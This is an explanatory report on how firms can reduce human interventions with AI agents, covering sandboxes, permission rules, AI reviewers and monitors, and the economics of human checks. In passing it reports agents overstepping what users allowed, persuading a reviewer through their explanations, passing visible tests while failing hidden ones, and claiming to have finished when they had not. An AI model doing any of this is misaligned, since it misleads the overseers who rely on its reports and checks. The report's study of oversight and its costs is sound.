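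Suppose a firm wants an agent to reject unsuitable job applicants, and 1,000 people apply. If no legal exception applies, someone has to take a real part in every rejection. If the firm can rely on consent and 20 of the rejected applicants ask for a human, it needs 20 interventions. The law requires the interventions in both cases, and their number depends on the legal basis, not on the agent's abilities.

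A person who only nominally makes a decision may not satisfy a legal requirement for human involvement. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. The rule on automated decisions may therefore still apply to a lender whose loan officer always follows the score. To know whether it has met the requirement, the lender has to consider whether the officer could have changed the result, which is close to what replays and parallel decisions are used to test.

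### What a label applies to

Whether an intervention is reducible or necessary depends on the system. Without the delegate agent, all 125 of Reboot's escalations would have reached the user instead of 29. Wang and colleagues ran their agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and say it is unknown how other models would behave. A newer model might not suggest stopping when 35 of 44 tests pass, or might stop for new reasons.

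Whether an intervention is necessary also depends on the task. The user had to decide what to do about picoc's fork function only because the translation could not contain unsafe code. With a looser requirement, the agent could have kept fork without the user having to decide, although the resulting program would have been harder to check for memory errors.

The date matters most for legal requirements. The high-risk rules for hiring systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. A firm that had planned its staffing around Article 14 could then relabel the same approval, although Article 22 of the GDPR still applied.

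A useful record of an intervention would give the agent's version, the type of task, any rule that requires the intervention, and the date someone last checked whether it was still needed. Interventions labeled "necessary" most need rechecking, because mistakes in that label are hard to see. If a firm removes an intervention that was needed, bad results may eventually reveal the error, but if it keeps one that wasn't, the work continues to succeed and the intervention appears to be the reason.

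## Ways to remove an intervention

Removing an intervention usually means getting the information, permission or correction from another source, or getting it from the person earlier. In the clinic example, the developer could have put the time zone in her brief, a standing rule could have permitted the database change, and a second model could have detected that the agent was writing a scheduler when the site already had one. Each substitute can also go wrong in ways the person would not have.

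### Fuller briefs and agreed plans

A fuller brief removes questions, along with corrections that only supply missing facts. But people spend more time writing the task, and an intervention rate doesn't count that time. Staff at the invented firm spent 180 minutes answering 60 questions. Spending two more minutes on each of the 100 briefs would take 200 minutes, so they would lose time even if the questions stopped entirely, though the agents would no longer wait for answers. A brief also can't contain preferences that people discover only when they see the agent's choice, like the toothpaste brand in the browser study.

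An agent can propose a plan before it changes anything, as in Claude Code's Plan Mode, so that one review can replace several later questions and corrections. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests, which suggests that they do think about the plans. It doesn't report whether runs with an accepted plan need fewer interventions afterwards. The new risk is that a person accepts a plan containing a mistake and the agent builds on it for hours before anyone looks.

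Users can also set a completion condition in advance. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a feature in which a separate model checks this condition whenever the agent is about to stop. If the condition isn't met, the agent continues, with the checker's reason as guidance. This could remove messages telling an agent to keep going, like those the user sent in Reboot. But the checker can't run commands or open files, and judges only what appears in the conversation. "All tests in this folder pass" works as a condition because the agent runs the tests and the output appears there, whereas the agent can satisfy "Finish the project" by claiming to have finished.

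### Corrections stored as instructions or tests

The developers of MatHarness wrote corrections into their agent's standing instructions as reusable skills. This works only if the agent follows the instructions, and agents often don't. *Wink*, from Meta, used a model to search production runs for failures to follow instructions, and flagged 18.7% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2% with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

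A test is more dependable when the lesson can be written as one. If the clinic's developer adds a test that checks reminder times in both time zones, the agent sees the failure and can fix it before she hears of it. The new error is that the agent may pass the test without doing what the person wanted. For example, Reboot's picoc translation passed nearly all the tests the agents could see but about half of the hidden ones.

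Instruction files can also request permissions for the agent, and these tend to remain after they are no longer needed. *Aletheia* (2026) proposes running a task with every permission the file requests, then running it again with one permission removed and the text of the instructions unchanged. If the second result still passes the project's tests, the agent didn't need that permission for that task. A denied operation doesn't count as a failure, because the agent may complete the task another way. The check resembles the replays described earlier, but it only covers the task that was run, and another task may need the permission.

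### Standing permissions

With a standing permission, a person decides once about a type of action and the system applies that decision each time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this with two alternatives. In the study, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

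| | Approved every action | Model screened actions | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The rules removed about 40% of the prompts but saved only about 9% of the time, and that saving could be due to chance. They also gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions one at a time. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them as prompts, compared with 40% in the group that was prompted for every action. People who had just written rules may have assumed that whatever still reached them was probably fine, though the study didn't test this. Yan recruited some of the third group later and without random assignment, so the groups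 may also have differed from the start.

A rule also needs a way to determine which actions it covers. Yan built a classifier for this and tested it separately. When a simulated user chose "never" for a type of action, the classifier let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed.

Developers also write standing rules, and many are very broad. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command. It says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules that allow nearly as much. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. A rule that somebody wrote to stop one annoying prompt can allow many commands they never considered.

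Narrower rules don't fully solve this. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) notes that the same action can be acceptable or forbidden depending on who authorised it. For example, a customer-service agent may issue a refund that the shop has agreed to, but not an identical one that it hasn't. A rule based only on the operation will either allow both or block both. Standing permissions therefore suit actions that are harmless every time, such as running a project's tests.

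### Restricted environments

A *sandbox* is an environment that limits which files an agent can change and which network addresses it can reach. The agent works inside it without asking for permission, because a mistake can damage only what the sandbox contains. The person sets the limits once and then handles only requests to cross them.

A sandbox can remove most approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. OpenAI's own network rules allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

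A sandbox's limits must be loose enough that the agent can work without frequent permission prompts, but tight enough to protect against harm. Sandboxes also don't suit tasks meant to affect something outside them, such as emailing a clinic's patients.

*Aegis OS* (2026) gives the agent a copy of the project to work in and asks for a single approval when the changes are ready to go into the original. In 50 scripted runs of 30 actions each, this cut prompts by 94%, from about 17 per run to one. The reduction follows almost directly from the design, because the system asks only once per task. The runs involved no real users, so they don't show whether a person can judge a run's actions together at the end as well as they could judge them separately. Some of the time people would have spent answering prompts probably moves into the final review.

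### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the August 2026 post. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

At a 97% approval rate and half a minute per approval, people spend about eight hours on approvals for every 1,000 prompts. Most of those approvals are probably for routine commands, which is a good reason to think that many of the prompts could be removed.

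The approval rate counts all refusals equally, whether a user refused a harmless command because they wanted a different one or refused a command that would have deleted the clinic's appointments. A 97% approval rate therefore doesn't show that the 30 refusals are unimportant. A replacement that approved everything would agree with people 97% of the time, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that a replacement is good. A replacement should be judged by how it handles dangerous proposals, which aren't the same as the 30 that people refused, because people also approve things they shouldn't.

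Anthropic tested that last point with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a real database. But the result suggests that some of the 970 approvals were mistakes.

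The approval rate for each type of action is more useful than the overall rate. Cheng and Cheng suggest automating repeated approvals, which is reasonable for a type of action with 500 approvals and little potential for harm. But three approvals out of three for database deletions are almost no evidence that deletions can safely be approved automatically.

### Models that decide routine approvals

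A company can send a prompt to another model instead of removing it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent may read files and edit those inside the project without any check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a separate model. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic found that an agent could use them to talk the reviewer into a bad decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decisions return to the user.

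Codex has a similar reviewer for requests to leave its sandbox. OpenAI says this changes who reviews the requests but doesn't grant new permissions, since the sandbox's limits stay the same. In the breakdown of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. So 720 interruptions became three, which matches OpenAI's claim that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often.

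At the invented firm, the same reduction would remove nearly all the approvals but save little of the human time, unless each prompt also breaks someone's concentration.

The reviewer can let a dangerous action through or block a harmless one. Both companies have published rates for each.

| Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of Claude overstepping, and 10,000 ordinary staff actions | 17% | 0.4% |
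| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | Not tested |
| Anthropic: the planted commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% | Not tested |
| OpenAI: artificial cases of Codex overstepping, and real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |

The 17% is the most realistic figure for missed dangers because it comes from real sessions, but with 52 cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The two figures for harmless actions have different denominators. OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of requests to leave the sandbox, and as a share of all actions it is 0.07%.

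Anthropic's first pass alone would miss 6.6% of dangerous actions and block 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second pass cuts needless blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Anthropic considers the needless blocks tolerable because each one makes the agent retry once instead of ending the session. In most of the misses it examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise overwriting its history. The same difficulty in judging what a user has authorised limits standing rules.

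Whether the model is an improvement depends on what it replaces. The model blocked 89% of the planted commands, most of which the testers approved. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. The second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and the percentages depend on which sessions the system flagged. Anthropic, which sells the product, ran both comparisons. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

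Another objection is that a model's decisions are never certain. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, finds protections that rely on AI unconvincing because they don't give the same answer every time, and prefers sandboxes with fixed limits. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn against treating their reviewer as a guarantee of security. Sandboxes and AI reviewers work well together, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

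### Monitors that redirect the agent

A monitor that checks the direction of an agent's whole run, rather than single actions as approval models do, can replace some of the corrections people make when they see an agent going astray. *Wink* describes one that Meta uses with its own developers' coding agents. Every few steps, a model reads the run so far and checks for departures from the user's instructions, repetitive loops and repeated failures to use a tool. When it finds one, it adds a note, hidden from the user, to the agent's conversation, for example telling the agent to stop rereading a file it has already read. The agent keeps working while the monitor reads, so the check doesn't slow it down.

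Meta found at least one of these problems in about 29% of 42,807 sampled runs. The agent recovered 91% of the time in runs where the monitor stepped in once, and 79% of the time where it stepped in more often. "Recovered" means that the same problem didn't return in the next 15 steps and the agent made clear progress, so the run may still have failed. A model made these judgements. Meta's researchers checked a few dozen by hand and found that about 86% of the recoveries were real. The recovery rate has no comparison group, and some agents would have recovered without the monitor. The researchers noticed cases where the agent had already recovered by the time the monitor's note arrived.

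Two other tests did have a comparison group, and the effects were much smaller. In one, the monitor found trouble in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched, compared with 15.1% when it also sent notes. In the other, the 15-day live test described earlier, interventions per session fell by 4.2%, which would reduce the invented firm's 310 interventions to about 297. The small drop makes sense because a monitor of this kind can't supply a missing fact, a preference or a permission.

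Agents failed to recover most often because they ignored the note (37%) or ended the task too early (22%). The monitor can also create interventions, since its note may lead an agent that has drifted from its instructions to stop and ask the user how to continue. The researchers consider these pauses justified but count the extra turns as a drawback.

### Models trained to choose between three responses

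HiSentinel acts earlier than Wink, before each action runs. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to choose between allowing the action, redirecting the agent with advice, and pausing for a person. A redirect replaces a human correction, but a pause adds an intervention, on the assumption that the agent lacks something only a person has.

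The training data, SWE-Intervene, consists of 6,923 moments from recorded coding runs, about a third of them from SWE-chat. GPT-5.5 was given what happened next and labelled each moment by whether stepping in would have made the task more likely to succeed, so an imperfect action that the agent was already fixing counted as "allow". People then checked 2,252 proposed interventions and rejected 570 (25.3%), mostly because the agent could have recovered alone. A larger model that was also given the outcomes helped train the small models, which are given only what has happened so far.

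The table gives the share of tasks completed with the larger of the two HiSentinel models. The first set is 50 bug fixes in real software projects. The second is 100 tasks from the Ask or Assume benchmark, each with an important detail removed.

| Coding agent | Bug fixes, alone | Bug fixes, with HiSentinel | Missing details, alone | Missing details, with HiSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
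| Devstral | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

Zhao and colleagues report the largest gains, of up to 14 and 10 percentage points. The strongest agent gained the least, and its token use rose by more than half on both sets. On 50 tasks, six percentage points is only three tasks.

In the best result, with Qwen3-Coder, eight tasks went from failure to success and one went from success to failure. Luck alone would produce a split that lopsided about one time in 25. When Zhao and colleagues reused earlier calculations to save computing, only 13 of 896 decisions changed in a matched check, but the number of completed tasks fell from 22 to 18, which erased more than half of the gain.

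Of HiSentinel's 242 interventions in that run, 109 were judged beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. An existing method that advises the agent every five steps intervened 284 times, but only three were beneficial. It saved one task and lost six, so frequent advice from a poor monitor can be worse than none.

These experiments measured task completion, not the time people spent. A model played the user and answered the agent's questions, so the experiments can't show whether HiSentinel would reduce the work people do.

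### Asking needlessly and failing to ask

An agent that decides when to ask questions can waste the person's time by asking one whose answer wouldn't change the work, or it can guess when it needed an answer, which may ruin the result. *PersonaCUABench* found both errors. Most of its agents' questions weren't about a missing requirement, and most models rarely asked when one was missing.

Benchmarks score missed and needless questions differently. Ask or Assume checks whether the agent completed the task, so a missed question usually shows up as a failure, but a needless one has almost no penalty because the simulated user answers at once. Zhao and colleagues limited how often HiSentinel could intervene, which discourages endless questions, but did not count the simulated user's time in the model's cost.

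SWE-Intervene compares each decision with a label and reports *F1*, which combines the share of the model's interventions that were right with the share of necessary interventions that it made. Both unnecessary and missed interventions therefore lower the score. HiSentinel scored 93% on pauses but 66% on redirects. The score for pauses is less impressive than it looks because most of those examples come from moments when an agent did stop to ask a person, and Zhao and colleagues removed the questions that turned out to be unnecessary. The benchmark therefore contains few cases in which an agent should have asked and didn't.

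F1 also treats the two errors as equally bad, though they rarely are. In the invented example below, 30 of 100 runs need a question. Each question takes a person three minutes to answer, and each missed question leads to 60 minutes of rework.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 60 | 20 |
| Needless questions | 32 | 2 |
| Missed questions | 2 | 12 |
| F1 | 62% | 72% |
| Human minutes | 300 | 780 |

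Agent B has the better score but takes more than twice as much of people's time. If a missed question led to less than 12 minutes of rework, agent B would take less of their time than the other agent.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they tested two weaker versions of HiSentinel. Both raised fewer false alarms but missed more real problems, and they completed 34% and 36% of the bug fixes instead of 44%. They suggest that an agent can sometimes recognise a false alarm and carry on, while an uncaught mistake goes ahead. This applies to advice given to an agent, but a needless question to a person takes up their time even if they recognise it immediately.

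## When a human check is worth its cost

A needless question costs a person a few minutes, whereas a mistake that nobody catches can cost much more. Approvals and reviews involve the same trade-off, and one inequality describes it. A check is worth keeping when

*error rate × chance the person catches the error × loss > cost of the person's time*

The loss is what the firm saves by catching the error. If redoing a bad spreadsheet takes an hour whether someone spots the problem today or next week, that hour isn't part of the loss.

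Suppose that staff time at the invented firm costs $1 a minute and that 1% of the actions its agent proposes are mistakes. People spend half a minute on each approval and catch half of the mistakes, so 200 approvals cost $100 and stop one mistake. Approvals are worth their cost if a mistake costs more than $100 on average. Reviews take ten minutes each. If 10% of results contain a mistake and reviewers catch 60% of those mistakes, 100 reviews cost $1,000 and catch six. Reviews are then worth their cost if a mistake costs more than about $167 on average.

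| Check | Error rate | Share caught | Cost per check | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1% | 50% | $0.50 | $100 |
| Review | 10% | 60% | $10 | $167 |
| Approval by an inattentive person | 1% | 13.6% | $0.50 | $368 |
| Approval after a model has stopped 80% of mistakes | 0.2% | 50% | $0.50 | $500 |

The 13.6% is the share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. The row with a model applies to firms that already use an AI reviewer, where a person's check is worth only the extra problems it catches. That row assumes the person still catches half of the problems the model misses, which is optimistic if the two tend to miss the same things.

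A rough estimate of the loss is often enough to decide whether a check is worthwhile, because many actions are far from the break-even point. A command that runs the clinic's tests can waste a few minutes at worst. Deleting the appointments table might cost the clinic $50,000, so a half-minute approval is worthwhile even if only one such proposal in 50,000 is a mistake. This again assumes that the person catches half of the mistakes, and someone who has approved thousands of good proposals in a row may not be reading them.

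The average loss can mislead when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose that out of every 100 mistakes, 90 cost $20 each and 10 cost $1,000 each. A person who catches half of each kind saves the firm 59 cents per approval, slightly more than the 50 cents each approval costs. Another person who also catches 50 mistakes, but only one of the large ones, saves about 20 cents per approval. Firms should do the calculation separately for each type of action.

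The error rate is also hard to know without checking. When 300 checks find no mistakes, the true rate is probably below 1% if the checkers catch every mistake, or below 2% if they miss half. A firm that drops routine approval therefore has reason to keep checking a sample of actions. Where a law reserves a decision for a person, the firm has to keep the check whatever the inequality implies.

### Waiting, false alarms and the cost of automating

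A check costs more than the person's time. Suppose the agent waits 20 minutes on average for an approval and each minute of delay costs the firm 5 cents. Waiting then adds $1 per approval, twice the cost of the person's time. If people also wrongly refuse 2% of harmless actions, and each of these refusals costs $5 while the agent finds another way, that adds about 10 cents. Together, these costs bring the total to $1.60 and raise the break-even loss from $100 to $320. If the person needs two more minutes to get back to their previous task, the break-even loss rises to about $720.

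The delay from a human check matters very little if the agent runs overnight and nobody needs the result until morning, but it matters a lot if a customer is waiting for a refund. How disruptive the interruption is also depends on how many other agents need the same person's attention.

Replacing a human check with a rule or a test has a one-time cost, which a firm can spread over later runs. Suppose a rule takes three hours to write and test, at a cost of $180, and catches as many mistakes as people did. If each approval costs 50 cents, the invented firm recovers the $180 after 360 approvals, or 180 tasks. If each approval costs $1.60, it recovers the money after about 56 tasks.

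The rule may also catch fewer mistakes than people did. If it catches 40% of them instead of 50%, and the average mistake costs $100, the firm loses an extra 10 cents per approval. The rule then pays for itself after 450 approvals instead of 360. If the average mistake costs $1,000, the extra loss is $1 per approval, which is more than the rule saves, so it never pays for itself.

An intervention can therefore be reducible and still not worth removing. Suppose people make the same eight-minute correction once in every 100 tasks, and a permanent fix costs $180. The firm would need 2,250 tasks to recover the cost. By then it may have changed its agent, and a new model might not need the correction or might ignore the fix. A fix is more likely to be worth its cost when the intervention recurs in every run. Fixing a one-off intervention is worthwhile only if the same problem would otherwise have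 returned often enough.

### One check for several steps

A firm can also save time by checking several steps at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do each step by hand or have an AI do it and then check the output. Consecutive steps can also form a *chain*, in which the AI does all of them and the person checks only the last output. For example, a data scientist might have an AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then check only the report.

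For a single step, let *t* be the time a person spends on one attempt, which covers writing the prompt and checking the output, and let *q* be the chance that the attempt succeeds. If it fails, the person tries again. On average this takes 1 ÷ *q* attempts, so

*expected human time for one step = t ÷ q*

An attempt at a chain succeeds only if the AI gets every step right, but each attempt needs only one check:

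*expected human time for a chain = t of the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)*

If *t* is 4 minutes and *q* is 0.9, one step takes 4.4 minutes on average, and two steps with separate checks take 8.9. Chaining them with a single check at the end takes 4.9 minutes (4 ÷ 0.81). The chain fails more often than a single step (19% of attempts compared with 10%), but each failure adds only four minutes. When both steps have the same *t* and *q*, the chain takes less time than two separate checks if *q* is above 0.5.

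Under the formula, the best chain length grows much longer as the AI becomes more reliable. With these numbers, it is best to check after every nine or ten steps, which takes 1.1 minutes of human time per step. If *q* rises to 0.99, it is best to check after about every 100 steps, which takes 0.11 minutes per step.

Including a step in a chain can also save time when a person would do that step faster by hand. Suppose a person can do the first of the two steps in 2 minutes, compared with 4.4 minutes with the AI. If they do it themselves and check the AI's work on the next step, the total is 6.4 minutes. The chain still takes 4.9 minutes, because including the first step adds only half a minute of expected checking and saves 2 minutes of work.

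Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example with three steps, which take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time by hand. The AI succeeds 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step is considered separately, the first two are quicker by hand, so the AI does only the last and the total is 35.4 units. A chain of all three takes 15.6, even though the AI usually fails at the middle step and the person goes through almost four attempts on average. Chaining the middle step with only the last one would take longer than doing the middle step by hand. Including it in the full chain saves time because it connects the long first step, which the AI does reliably, to the final check.

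The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, the AI does two steps of a job fairly well and two badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the plan with the lowest total is to do everything by hand, at 28 units. If the two good steps are next to each other, a chain covers both and the total falls to about 24. In the model, better AI also reduces human work unevenly. An improvement may leave the best arrangement unchanged until a small further gain makes a longer chain worthwhile and removes a check.

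### Evidence for chaining

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on two datasets. One is O*NET, a US government database that breaks more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. It doesn't give the order in which people do the tasks, so the researchers had a language model order them. The other is a catalogue of business processes with 13,482 steps in 525 groups, recorded in order by practitioners. The researchers used Anthropic's data on Claude usage to identify which steps people do with AI. For the business processes, they had to match each step to the most similar O*NET task, which left only 4% of steps marked as done with AI.

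They found three patterns:

- Steps done with AI tend to be next to each other. The average run was 1.45 steps in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, and both were longer than in randomly rearranged versions of the data.
- In O*NET, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if people also used AI for the task immediately before or after it. This compares tasks within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. Tasks two places away made no clear difference.
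- Among business processes with a similar share of steps suited to AI, people used AI less when those steps were scattered. The researchers did not detect this in O*NET, possibly because its order is only an estimate.

The researchers emphasise that these are associations, and an average run length of 1.45 steps means that more than half of the runs were a single step. The tests show that AI use clusters, as the model predicts, but they don't show that people check each cluster only once, because a step counted as done with AI whether or not a person checked it.

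### When the checker misses mistakes

The formula *t* ÷ *q* assumes that the person recognises every failed attempt and keeps trying until one succeeds. Real checkers miss some failures and accept the bad result. The table includes these missed failures in the two-step example, but ignores the chance that a later check catches a mistake that an earlier check missed.

| What the person catches | Two checks: minutes | Two checks: bad results accepted | One check: minutes | One check: bad results accepted |
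|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure | 8.9 | 0% | 4.9 | 0% |
| 60% of failures | 8.5 | 8.3% | 4.5 | 8.6% |
| 60% in the step they check, 30% in an earlier step | 8.5 | 8.3% | 4.4 | 11.2% |

People spend less time when they check poorly, because they accept bad results instead of asking for another attempt. A firm that tracked only time spent would see this as an improvement.

The chain adds few bad results if the person notices mistakes from the earlier step as easily as those from the last one, but the earlier ones may be harder to notice. A report can read well even though the agent used the wrong data two steps earlier, just as the spreadsheet in *From Review to Reuse* could look complete without the filtering it needed. If the person catches only 30% of the earlier mistakes, the chain saves 4.1 minutes per job but lets through almost three more bad results in every 100. At $1 a minute,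 the chain is worth using only if a bad result costs less than about $145.

Checking a chain may also take longer than checking only its last step. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this but leave it out of their model. They argue that chaining still helps if the extra checking time is less than the time the added step would take on its own. In the example with the two-minute manual step, chaining stops being worthwhile if checking the chain takes about 1.2 minutes longer than checking the last step alone.

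The model also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm and that the next attempt is independent of it. An agent can redraft a report but can't take back an email to the clinic's patients, so a check before sending is still valuable even if the steps before it form a chain. An agent that misunderstood the task may also fail the same way each time, in which case the person spends more time on checks than the formula predicts.

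Over a longer period, firms can also change who does the checking. In the paper's long-run version, wages depend on the skills a job requires, and a chain requires only the skill to check its last step. A lower-paid employee may therefore be able to do the check, but they may catch fewer mistakes if they have never done the earlier steps themselves.

### How GDPval counts review and rework

The value of a check also depends on how long it takes compared with the work itself. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, gives both times. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks. On a subset of 220, other professionals compared a model's output with a human expert's without being told which was which. The experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at median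 wages. Judging the output took 109 minutes, worth $86.

The simplest estimate of the time saved divides the expert's time by the model's, which makes GPT-5 90 times faster. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens if an expert reviews the output and does the task from scratch when it isn't good enough:

*expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time*

GPT-5's win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred its output to the human's, was 39%. If the expert reviews one attempt and does the task by hand when it isn't good enough, the expected time is about 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for review, and 0.61 × 404 for the work by hand. The total is 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time is (4.5 + 109) / 0.39, or 291 minutes,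 which is 1.39 times faster.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, model alone | With one attempt, then redo | With repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The model saves time under either approach only if it wins more than about 28% of comparisons, because review takes 27% as long as the task and the model takes a few minutes to run. GPT-4o was well below that, so experts would have lost time by trying it first. With one attempt by GPT-5, experts still spend about 88% of the time the task would take without the model. This excludes the time spent writing the task. GDPval's instructions are detailed, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their length on average.

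Some of the assumptions make the savings look too small. An output that lost to an expert's isn't necessarily unusable, and an expert could repair it instead of starting again. Other experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing outputs as bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes, a little under half the time the expert would take working alone. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that reviews should get quicker as people gain experience with a task. They don't count the time a supervisor would often spend reviewing a human's work.

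Other assumptions make the savings look too large. The formula treats the review as always right, but two experts comparing the same outputs agreed only 71% of the time. The graders could also see a human expert's version next to the model's, which a reviewer at work normally can't. The analysis also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which the researchers say can be very high in some fields.

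The ratings can also be used to estimate when a GDPval review is worth its cost. About 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs were catastrophic, or roughly 1.8% of all its outputs. If reviewers caught every one and the review had no other benefit, an $86 review would be worthwhile when a catastrophic mistake cost more than about $4,700. If they caught 60%, the threshold would be about $7,800. A wrong diagnosis, one of the examples of a catastrophic output, could easily cost more than that.

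Newer models do much better, but the published speed figures rarely include review time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, the model beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of comparisons and produced its output more than 11 times faster. Including the 109-minute review and redoing every task the model lost reduces the speed-up to about 1.5 times. A later conference poster for *GDPval* reports that the top model won or tied roughly 74% of comparisons.

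Blockchain News' *GPT-5.4 GDPval Results* reports an estimate by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that GPT-5.4 saves 4 hours and 38 minutes on a seven-hour task. The estimate includes retries but allows only one hour for review. OpenAI measured review time at 109 minutes, which would reduce the saving by about 50 minutes for each attempt the person reviews. Mollick extrapolated his figure rather than measuring it.

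More recent comparisons tend to rank models against each other. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on its own adapted version of GDPval. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and a 45-point gap means GPT-5.6 Sol would win about 56% of its comparisons with GPT-6 Astra. These ratings don't measure how much human time either model would save.

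Better models reduce the time people spend redoing work, but not necessarily the time they spend reviewing it. If a model produced a perfect result instantly and people still spent 109 minutes reviewing it, they would finish 3.7 times faster than by hand. To finish even sooner, they would have to review faster or review less.

### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this limit will apply to the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and on experience that people gain gradually. Agents can therefore do more and more work that nobody can afford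 to check, and human capacity to verify, rather than intelligence, comes to limit growth.

Catalini and colleagues sort work into four groups according to these two costs:

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

They use this to explain why early AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks with higher stakes, more of their work moves into the runaway risk zone. Firms will still have reason to deploy agents for that work because their competitors will.

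A firm could have reason to drop a review that is worth keeping for society. Suppose a ten-minute review costs $10, 10% of results contain a mistake, and reviewers catch 60% of them. If a mistake costs $300 in total, the review saves $18 on average, more than it costs. But if the firm bears only $100 of that and its customers bear the rest, the review saves the firm only $6, less than it costs. Catalini and colleagues call for liability rules that make firms bear the full cost of mistakes, which would make the firm's calculation match society's.

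They also expect people to become worse at checking. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, and if agents do those tasks, fewer people will develop the expertise to review them. Experts who write down what they know also help to train the systems that replace them. Both effects lower the chance of catching an error in the inequality, which makes each check less valuable. Firms may then drop more checks even if mistakes are at least as common and costly as before.

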